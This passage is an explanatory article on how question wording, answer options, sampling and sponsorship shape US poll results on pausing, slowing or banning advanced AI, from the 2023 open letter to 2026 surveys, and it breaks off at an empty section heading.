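# Question wording and framing effects in polls on pausing or slowing AI

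## How polls ask about slowing AI and how wording is tested

Since spring 2023, polling firms and campaign groups have asked people, mostly in the United States, whether developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should slow down, pause or stop. Reported support ranges from about a fifth of respondents to more than four fifths.

A single survey can contain almost that whole range. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 online survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a US group that argues for regulating AI. In that survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. When the institute later offered a choice between no regulation and a ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems, 63% chose the ban. When it then offered a choice between the same ban and "regulatory guardrails",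 meaning compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models, 21% chose the ban. The same voters answered all three questions, so a difference in samples cannot explain the spread.

Slowing AI has also become a political issue in the United States. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults thought in September 2026 that AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that by then even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one because he feared it would give China an advantage.

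### The letter of March 2023

Polling on a pause began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed.

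The letter's request was narrower than much of the discussion around it. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market, and that very few developers could train the models the letter covered anyway. Fortune (2023) nevertheless used a headline about a six-month ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that smarter-than-human AI could wipe out humanity, wrote in TIME that six months would be better than nothing, but he declined to sign because he thought the letter's request was too small.

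On 3 April, within days of the letter's release, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those asked, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. YouGov did not tell respondents that the pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, or that the letter called for governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

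### The parts of a question

A pollster who writes a question about slowing AI makes at least six decisions, and can change any one without changing the others. Three examples to compare are YouGov's question, the AI Policy Institute's question about a ban, and an item from the 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

| Part | YouGov, April 2023 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Axios, May 2025 |
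|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pause on some kinds of AI development | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | Developing AI slowly |
| Who acts | Researchers, at the signatories' request | Government, by law | Companies |
| Duration | Six months | Until research proves safety | Open |
| Arguments supplied | The signatories' fears | None for the ban beyond the need to prove safety | Getting it right the first time |
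| Costs stated | None | None | Delayed breakthroughs |
| Answers offered | Degrees of support and opposition, or unsure | The ban, one alternative, or not sure | Slowly or quickly |
| Result | 69% support | 63% or 21% choose the ban, depending on the alternative | 77% slowly |

Responses may depend on who respondents think would carry out the pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Americans on the pause later in April 2023, found that support for a federal AI regulator varied by party while support for the pause did not. Its researchers suggested, but did not test, that some respondents had pictured companies pausing voluntarily. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, may also play a part, because a pause may look different as a government intervention than as a company's decision to hold back.

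The length of a pause can be just as ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". Some respondents may take that to mean a pause of a few months, and others a permanent one.

Asking people to agree or disagree with a statement invites acquiescence (the tendency to agree whatever the statement is), while a forced choice makes them pick between stated alternatives with no middle position. Offering a "not sure" option can also change the results. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" in February 2026. AP-NORC, the polling centre behind Labow's report, found nearly the same share that September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too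 slow, whereas 27% of AP-NORC's respondents thought it about right, 8% thought it too slow, and almost nobody fell outside the three answers. Pew's unsure respondents look like people who would otherwise have chosen "about right" or "too slowly", though seven months of news between the polls may also explain some of the difference.

Earlier questions in a poll may also affect answers. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about the ban after questions that mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. However, earlier questions may not matter much. In April 2023, YouGov worried that its question on the pause had influenced answers to the next one, on whether AI might end the human race. It ran a second poll that put the extinction question first and made several other changes. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction.

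### Comparing polls and randomising wording

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 people and estimated that 51% of US adults supported the pause and 25% opposed it. Support was 18 points lower than in YouGov's first result. The researchers thought their more neutral framing might explain the difference. They mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and they included the opposing view of other technology leaders. But they also offered a neutral answer, which YouGov had not, and 20% chose it. They recruited from Prolific, a different pool of online respondents, and asked more than two weeks later. We can't tell from the two totals how much each of these differences contributed.

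The same question can produce different results. In a wording test on 7–11 April, YouGov repeated its original question with part of a new sample, and support was 61%, eight points lower than on 3 April. The new respondents were adult citizens instead of all adults, they had just answered questions about human extinction, and the letter was no longer fresh news. An eight-point gap between two firms asking different questions is therefore poor evidence that wording caused the difference.

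Sponsorship also complicates these polls. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause and, since 2025, for a prohibition on superintelligence. A sponsor decides what to ask, which alternatives to compare and which result to put first in the press release, although the institute's campaigning does not make its figures wrong.

A split-sample experiment removes most of these differences. The pollster draws one sample and randomly assigns respondents to groups, called arms, that get different wordings. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Respondents in every arm also answer at the same time, for the same sponsor. A gap between arms larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the wording.

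Greenberg and Harris (2022), in *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact*, ran an experiment of this kind on US military spending, with 1,350 mostly conservative Americans. When respondents could answer that the government spent too little, too much or about the right amount, 30% chose "too little". In the group that wasn't offered "about the right amount", 61% did. Because respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, the gap can't be attributed to different samples, as it might be if the figures came from separate pollsters.

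The experiment shows that the answer depends on the format, but not which figure reflects opinion more accurately. It also cannot separate the effects of changes made together. If one group reads about both a longer pause and its economic cost, the pollster learns only the combined effect.

### Framing, and differences that are not framing

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things. Equivalence framing means describing the same option in logically equivalent words. The standard example is the "Asian disease" problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of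 saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first programme. Saving exactly 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as losing exactly 400, so if participants read the numbers as exact, the difference came from the wording and not the programmes.

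Emphasis framing means drawing attention to some considerations, such as dangers or benefits, and not to others. In another part of their experiment, Greenberg and Harris had some respondents read about the negative effects of military spending and others about its geopolitical justifications. On a scale from −1 ("too much") to 1 ("too little"), the first group's average answer was −0.06 and the second's was 0.36. It is not illogical for the groups to answer differently, since they had read different reasons. YouGov's line about "profound risks" is an example of emphasis framing.

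The distinction between equivalence and emphasis framing is not always clear. Greenberg and Harris also gave current military spending either as a share of all federal spending or as a share of discretionary spending, the part not already committed to programmes such as pensions. "Too little" was the answer of 62% of respondents given the first figure and 26.5% of those given the second. The two percentages are separate facts about the budget, and neither follows from the other, so the result is closer to emphasis than to equivalence, although Greenberg and Harris describe them as one number expressed in two ways.

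A gap between support for a "pause" and support for a "ban" may not be either kind of framing effect, because the two words usually refer to different policies. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, by agreement if possible. The AI Policy Institute's ban would outlaw all more powerful systems until research showed them to be safe. The superintelligence prohibition that the Future of Life Institute now promotes would last until it had strong public support and broad scientific consensus on safety, but it would allow work on lesser systems. Someone who accepts the six-month halt but rejects the AI Policy Institute's ban is responding to what the policies would do. The preference can also run the other way, as with Yudkowsky, who wants a shutdown and is not satisfied by a pause.

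A slowdown differs from a pause or a ban because development continues at a lower speed. The headline result of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) poll was that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. To test the effect of the word alone, a pollster would have to change only the label and keep the scope, duration and enforcement the same. Fortune's headline writer in effect made such a change by calling a six-month pause a six-month ban.

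Part of the June 2026 puzzle has the same explanation. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A voter who ranks guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last can consistently choose the ban in one question and reject it in another. The 82% figure is harder to interpret because that statement was presented without an alternative, it concerned only systems smarter than humans, and a voter might think that compulsory guardrails would satisfy it.

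### Panels, weights and the error of a difference

Many online polls on AI use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. For its second poll in April 2023, YouGov took a random sample of Americans from a large official survey and selected panel members to match it. It then weighted the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others, so that the results matched the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. AP-NORC instead uses a probability-based panel, which recruits members by random selection.

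Weighting corrects only for what the pollster has measured. If people who join panels are keener on technology than others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education won't remove that bias. Rethink Priorities checked for one form of this bias by adjusting for how often people use the internet, which barely changed its estimates. The problem is milder in a split-sample experiment because both arms share the panel's biases, although an effect might still be larger or smaller among the wider public.

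Chance will produce some gap between two arms even when the wording makes no difference. Suppose a share p1 of the n1 people in one arm supports a pause, and a share p2 of the n2 people in the other. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it would typically stray by luck, is

**√[ p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 ]**

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Each arm brings its own uncertainty and the two add up under the square root, so the difference is always less certain than either figure alone.

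If a poll splits 1,000 people into three arms of about 333 and support is near 60%, the difference between any two arms has a standard error of 3.8 points and a margin of error of about 7.4. That is more than twice the 3 points or so that a pollster would normally quote for the full sample. A wording that moved support by five points would usually go undetected, and a finding of "no significant effect" would rule out little more than a very large effect. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point effect requires roughly 1,500 people per arm. Tversky and Kahneman could detect their effect with about 150 people per group only because the gap was 50 points.

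Weighting widens the margin of error further. When some answers count more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so it is only as precise as one from a smaller sample. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a design effect of 1.68 for 1,330 adults, which leaves about as much information as a simple random sample of 790 and makes the margin 30% wider. The AI Policy Institute's margin of 4.2 points, where a simple random sample of 1,007 would give 3.1, implies a design effect of around 1.85. With Annenberg's design effect, the margin in the three-arm example grows from 7.4 points to 9.6.

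The formula also assumes that the two arms contain different people, so it does not apply to the drop from 63% to 21% in June 2026. There, the same voters answered both questions and had already chosen for or against the ban before answering the second.

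## Three readings of the poll results

People who study these polls, or campaign with them, draw three conclusions. Some think the public wants AI slowed and that wording changes little. Others think most respondents have no view to report, so they take one from the question. A third group thinks people want safeguards, and back a pause mainly because they dislike having no rules. Someone can hold parts of more than one view, and the report on Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll has passages that support each of them.

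### The public wants AI slowed, whatever the wording

Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov had, but still called support "robust across different framings and surveys". YouGov's follow-up wordings had drawn 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% in opposition. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in those versions and in Rethink Priorities' own.

Campaigners for caution read their own polls the same way. The Future of Life Institute reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI would very likely do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Respondents who scored well on a test of AI knowledge were especially likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which summarises a survey on AI, morality and sentience, advised AI safety advocates that they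 could expect to be "relatively successful with strong proposals for risk mitigation". Pollsters who aren't campaigning have found similar caution. Labow reported that about eight in ten US adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

The broadest recent comparison comes from the research site Our World in Data. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, put together five US surveys from March to October 2026:

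- Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% took the middle answer.
- Gallup (2026) asked 3,270 adults about AI's overall impact and also offered a middle answer. Again, 9% gave the positive one.
- Quinnipiac University (2026) telephoned 1,397 adults and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good. 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.
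- Ipsos asked 2,545 adults how good or bad AI was for society. 17% answered "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents also gave more negative answers than positive ones.

Roser had expected wording to matter, and was surprised that the direction of the results never changed. The size of the gap did change, with negative answers outnumbering positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The middle answer may have attracted far more of the mildly positive respondents than of the negative ones, but this is only a guess, because the two pollsters also asked about different things. Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Pew's ratio was about two to one in 2021, but its question that year asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples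 (Pew Research Center, 2025).

Roser included only surveys with random samples. As a warning about opt-in panels, he cited an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas the Pew Research Center got 3% from its randomly recruited panel. Pew explains that some people rush through opt-in surveys for the payment and tend to answer "yes" or "approve". YouGov, Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute all used opt-in samples for their questions on a pause or a ban, so Roser's rule would exclude them all. Careless respondents may also have inflated some of their totals.

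The comparison also concerns general feeling about AI, which can differ from opinion on a pause. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse, yet twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it. Those who expected harm were more likely to support a pause, so general feeling is relevant, but pollsters can't use it in place of a question about policy.

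### The question makes the answer

Soon after YouGov published its first result, commenters on forums about AI risk objected that the pollster had told respondents about the letter's signatories but not its opponents. One argued more generally that people will answer questions about ideas they know nothing about, but that their answers are easy to sway and won't affect how they vote. Others gave examples from polls on other issues. Over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, but green parties had seen no surge in support. Almost half of US adults say they would ban factory farming, but most still buy its products. Another commenter replied that the farming comparison was unfair because a ban would take away something respondents want for themselves, which a pause on AI would not obviously do.

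Rethink Priorities had some of the same doubts about its own poll, and wanted further work to ensure such questions measured "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. It also noted that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction might mean that it is likely or only that it would be terrible. When Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood instead, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, about half the share that had told YouGov they were concerned. The same ambiguity affects a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

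Some polls point in the opposite direction from Roser's five. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. Soon afterwards, Rethink Priorities got the figures given above, 48% for more good and 31% for more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought might have made respondents think of hostile machines. The two polls also used different samples and answer options, so the description may not have caused the difference.

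One explanation is that respondents picture different things when asked about AI. In 2025 polls, Ipsos found Americans evenly split on whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more concern than excitement. To investigate the difference, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* repeated one of the polls with 500 adults and used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of. It concluded that people were not judging the same "AI". Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) went further by dropping the fixed answers and having 1,087 adults reply aloud to open-ended questions, arguing that multiple choice obscures people's contradictions and ambivalence.

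Another explanation is respondents' unfamiliarity with AI. *In AI We Trust, Or Not*, a commentary in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, revives the pollster Daniel Yankelovich's idea of "mushiness", which holds that an opinion is soft if the person holding it knows little about the subject or sees no personal stake in it. In the consumer survey it cites, 86% of frequent AI users were positive about AI becoming a bigger part of people's lives, compared with 44% of infrequent users. The commentary acknowledges that enthusiasm may lead to use, not the other way round, but still predicts that experience will "inevitably" bring trust.

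Some evidence counts against that prediction. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, more knowledgeable respondents were also more wary. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. Opinion does change, but more familiarity doesn't reliably make it more favourable.

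The low priority voters give AI is stronger evidence for the sceptics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said that public opinion on AI was still forming and that "nothing is stable or stagnant". Voters can still have opinions about an issue they rank low, however, and Jain expects views to harden quickly if the harm becomes visible.

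### Who pays for the question

Many of these polls come from organisations that want a particular answer. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a US think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, makes this accusation at length against a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm aligned with the Democrats. One question asked respondents to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. ITIF called such choices false because new technology can also raise living standards. It also objected that the pollsters had described an economy "rigged for the elite" before counting how many people agreed, and had tested a political advertisement with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

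The complaint about the forced choice is fair, but ITIF is selective too. It accepts as "actual public sentiment" the survey's finding that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, but dismisses as science fiction the same pollster's finding that 69% thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. A person can reasonably be hopeful about AI in general and fearful of a superintelligence, and neither answer shows whether that person wants a pause. ITIF also acknowledges that public anxiety about AI is real.

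Surveys of experts have attracted the same suspicion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers doubted the neutrality of AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers, because it had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism. Many people in that movement regard AI as a threat to human survival. The critics suggested that the funding might have influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction.

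Sponsorship is a reason to read the questionnaire closely, but it doesn't always push the result in the expected direction. In September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of US adults in an AP-NORC poll the same month, which had no such sponsor. AI also came last of the 13 issues that voters in the Bores poll said they cared about, an unwelcome result for the sponsor.

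### People want safeguards, not a halt

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, gives the clearest statement of the remaining view. In its June 2026 survey, support for a ban was high when the alternative was no regulation and low when the alternative was compulsory safeguards. The institute read the high figure as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". CBS News's headline finding, that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped, fits this view, as does the Future of Life Institute's result on significant harm, which was about AI "without proper safeguards".

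The institute's reading explains its own result well but is harder to apply to the 2023 polls. YouGov and Rethink Priorities asked whether people supported a pause and did not mention "no rules" as the alternative. The reading fits those polls only if respondents made that comparison themselves, which neither pollster checked. Someone could also want both a six-month pause and the safeguards.

The argument matters to campaigners, who must decide what to ask for. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compared campaigning for a pause with opposing housebuilding in Britain. Successful opponents there ask that new homes be affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, rather than demanding an end to building, and these conditions can stop a development anyway. Clare suggested that AI campaigners likewise ask for safety audits, ethics reviews and proof of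 safety before release. He thought this would be easier to sell and closer to what most people worried about AI want, which is safe progress rather than an end to progress. Some readers answered that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had campaigned openly against the technology itself. Others noted that if no company could prove its system safe, the rule would amount to a pause.

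The Rethink Priorities researchers replied that regulation was probably easier to advocate than a pause, but by less than the housing comparison implied. In their poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 21% did not, while 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The 19-point gap in support probably overstates the difference, because the reported results include neutral answers only for the pause question. Among people who took a side, 77% favoured regulation and 67% favoured the pause. The researchers still warned that "more extreme stances" might have little mass appeal.

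By 2026 the argument had moved from slogans to legislation. After Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* called a pause "bad policy and worse politics", even for people mainly concerned about catastrophe. He argued that an alliance of the populist left and right would repel the moderates whose votes a bill needs. If the alliance did succeed, he expected Congress to pass the popular domestic part before any international treaty was ready, which would push AI development to countries with less democratic control. He preferred transparency rules and independent audits, followed by narrower interventions where the audits found problems.

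*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that Leicht treats a pause as a gamble on a new and possibly worse starting position, when its purpose is to buy time to improve the present one. It adds that people propose a pause because they think measures like his are inadequate. *What happens after we stop AI* objects that "Stop AI" offers voters nothing better than a slower decline and so has "a low ceiling". Polls can test that objection, as well as Clare's claim about what is easier to sell. Leicht's main argument is about how legislators and foreign governments would behave, so polls have little bearing on it. A pause could have majority support and still fail in the way he describes.

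### Where the views part

The three readings imply different results when a pollster changes one part of a question. The simplest change is to call the same policy a "ban" instead of a "pause". If the public firmly wants AI slowed, this should make little difference. If respondents are making up answers on the spot, the label alone could change their answers. People who want safeguards might also react to the label, but only because "ban" suggests a stricter policy.

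Adding arguments or tradeoffs to a question is a tougher test of people's opinions. Respondents who are improvising should follow whichever argument the pollster supplies, while a majority with settled views should remain a majority after hearing the other side. Responses to a tradeoff are harder to interpret. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. The split could mean that respondents had weak opinions, or that they had firm opinions about both the danger of AI and the danger of falling behind.

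The safeguards view implies that support for a halt should fall when respondents can choose compulsory safeguards instead, so the main way to test it is to vary the answer options. Adding a middle option is a different test, which measures how many supporters were only leaning towards a halt. The three views imply little about whether respondents judge a pause as action or as inaction.

The last disagreement is over how settled opinion is. Roser's surveys show a negative mood under several wordings, but they don't show whether the same person would answer a question about a pause the same way a month later, or after hearing the case against a pause.

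## Pause, slow down, moratorium or ban: whether the word matters

No pollster appears to have published an experiment that changes only the label, offering some respondents a "pause" and others a "ban". The available evidence comes from comparing separate questions, and the comparisons conflict on which label is more popular. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, a list of that year's polls, includes AI Policy Institute questions in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 49% supported a pause. The polling firm Verasight found the reverse. In its *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, from January 2024, 47% of US adults favoured slowing down, while in its *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, from summer 2025, 67% favoured a pause. Something other than the label must have produced at least one of these gaps.

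### Whether AI is moving too fast

Many polls ask about the speed of AI development without naming a policy. An Economist poll by YouGov around the start of June 2026 found that 65% of US adult citizens thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Pew Research Center had found a similar share in February, and Labow reported a similar share for September. Three years before the YouGov poll, the figure was 49% in the AIMS survey on AI, morality and sentience, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024).

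| Poll | Respondents | What they judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | "The pace of AI development" | 49% | 30% ("fine") | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | How quickly AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist and YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | How quickly AI is advancing | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
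| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The development of AI in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Across the three 2026 polls, the share answering "about right" rises as the unsure share falls, while the "too fast" share barely changes. Pew's unsure respondents chose that answer rather than skipping the question, since Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) explains that the centre counts skipped questions separately. If they had split the same way as everyone else, removing the unsure option would have raised Pew's "too fast" share to about 75%, well above AP-NORC's result. People who think AI is moving too fast may be surer of their view than people who don't.

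The overall share was similar in both polls, but the gap between the parties was wider in the second. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown around the time of the second poll, as Ortutay and Sanders reported, and some Republicans may have followed him. AP-NORC also asked about AI in the US, which could have made some respondents think of competition with other countries.

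YouGov's own two results differed by more than the totals of the three polls did. On 9–11 May, 71% answered "too fast" to a similar question, six points more than in the poll less than three weeks later. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, put the later sample at 1,604 people. If the earlier sample was about the same size, the margin on the difference is roughly four points after allowing for weighting, so six points is somewhat more than chance would usually produce. A small change of wording or a few weeks of news could explain the rest.

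The exception is the Bores poll that Gold reported, in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points below AP-NORC's figure. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Polling voters instead of all adults doesn't seem to explain much of it either, because *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. The remaining explanations are the wording, the order of the questions and the choice of panel, and the totals aren't enough to separate their effects.

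Some of the rise since 2023 is probably real. AIMS offered nearly the same answers as Pew and had a similar share of unsure respondents, so the format is unlikely to explain a 14-point difference. But the panels differed, and "it's fine" may be an easier answer than "about the right pace".

In the AIMS survey, 49% of respondents thought the pace of AI development was too fast, but 71% supported government regulation that slows it, 71% supported public campaigns to slow it, and 69% supported a six-month pause. Some people who were content with the current pace, or unsure about it, evidently still supported slowing development.

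Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, explains little of this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives the same survey's average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.90 for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 for the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". Consistent answers would add up to 8, and these add up to 8.30, so acquiescence raised each average by only about 0.15.

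### Slowing down and pausing

The questions behind the opening comparison differ in much more than their verbs.

| Poll | Respondents | Policy as worded | Support | Oppose | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Americans, through YouGov | "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" | 72% | 12% (speed up) | 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Americans, through YouGov | A good thing "if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | 12% |
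| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Americans, through YouGov | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Public First, 2023 | Americans | Slow AI development, accelerate it or continue at around the same pace | 33% | 11% (accelerate) | 56%, including 39% for the same pace |
| Verasight, 18–24 January 2024 | 1,000 adults | Slow down or speed up, with a reason for each | 47% | 24% (speed up) | 29% |
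| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | "Temporary pause" on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% | 16% | 17% |

The AI Policy Institute's "slow down" question offered a choice between slowing AI down and developing and deploying it more quickly. Someone happy with the current pace had no matching answer and could choose slowing down as the more cautious option. Public First, another polling firm, included the current pace as an option. It was the most popular answer, and only 33% chose to slow AI. The two polls are not a controlled comparison, but they make it doubtful that 72% of Americans specifically wanted to slow AI in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two more versions of the institute's question, one more detailed than the other. It reports that 72% chose slowing down in both, while 8% chose speeding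 up in the less detailed version and 15% in the more detailed one.

The institute's pause question had no such forced comparison. Respondents could oppose the pause without asking for faster AI, and 26% took neither side. The pause was also "legally enforced", which may have put off people who would have accepted a voluntary one. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of October 2023 provides some evidence against that explanation, since 75% thought the government should restrict what private companies can do when training AI models. But restrictions can be much milder than a pause, so people could support them and still reject a legal halt.

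In the institute's remaining question, 62% thought it would be a good thing if AI progress were "stopped" or significantly slowed. Stopping sounds more drastic than a pause, so this result seems to count against the idea that stronger verbs reduce support. However, respondents could agree with the statement because they liked either half of it, and they were asked only whether the outcome would be good, not whether the government should bring it about.

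Verasight's question reassured respondents that the pause was temporary, that some experts had proposed it, and that it applied only to systems that could outperform humans at most tasks. Its reference to stronger regulations may have mattered most, because respondents who mainly wanted regulation could see the pause as a way to get it. The pause had 67% support, with 36% strongly and 31% moderately in favour. The firm's earlier question asked about slowing AI in general, and told respondents that faster development could improve lives and make economies richer. There were also eighteen months of news between the two questions. With so many differences, the 20-point advantage for the pause is weak evidence of the word's effect.

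Polls that use the same word can still find very different levels of support. AI Impacts lists three YouGov results from 2023 on support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development: 56%, 58% and 80%. About a quarter of respondents in the 56% poll did not take a side, while almost everyone in the 80% poll did. Counting only people who took a side, support rises to 74% in the first of these polls and 81% in the second, which narrows the gap from 24 points to about seven.

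When a single survey asks about both slowing and pausing AI, the difference in support can be modest. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. In AIMS, support for regulation that slowed AI was two points higher than support for a six-month pause. These questions also differed in more than the choice of word, but the sample was the same within each survey.

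### The survey that found 38%

*Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025) found much less support for slowing AI than most of these polls did. In March 2025, Short and Casper asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals for AI policy. Support ranged from 91% for measures to label AI-generated content to 38% for slowing the overall pace of AI development, the only proposal without majority support.

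The sample was small, but its sampling error of about 5.5 points either way, before weighting, is not enough to bring 38% close to the 71% in AIMS. The choice of states probably didn't lower the figure either. All three lean Democratic, and in AP-NORC's later poll Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast. Within the study, 80% of answers from liberal-leaning respondents were supportive, compared with 67% from conservative-leaning respondents. Working-class adults might differ from other people in these states, but they supported nearly everything else on the list.

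A more likely reason is that slowing AI appeared beside 17 more specific proposals. Respondents worried about AI could show it by supporting labels and other rules, without also endorsing a general slowdown. The proposal is also unusual because it makes slowness the objective. Verasight and the AI Policy Institute told respondents what the delay was for. Verasight's pause would last until regulation arrived, and the institute's conditional ban of June 2026 would last until research proved systems safe.

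The 38% seems less surprising next to Public First's 33% and Verasight's 47%. Those polls also gave people who disliked slowing AI an option other than faster development. The result fits the view that people prefer safeguards to a halt, but Short and Casper did not make respondents choose between them, so a person could have supported all 18 proposals. The 38% also measures only support, so the other 62% did not necessarily oppose slowing AI.

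### Stopping and banning

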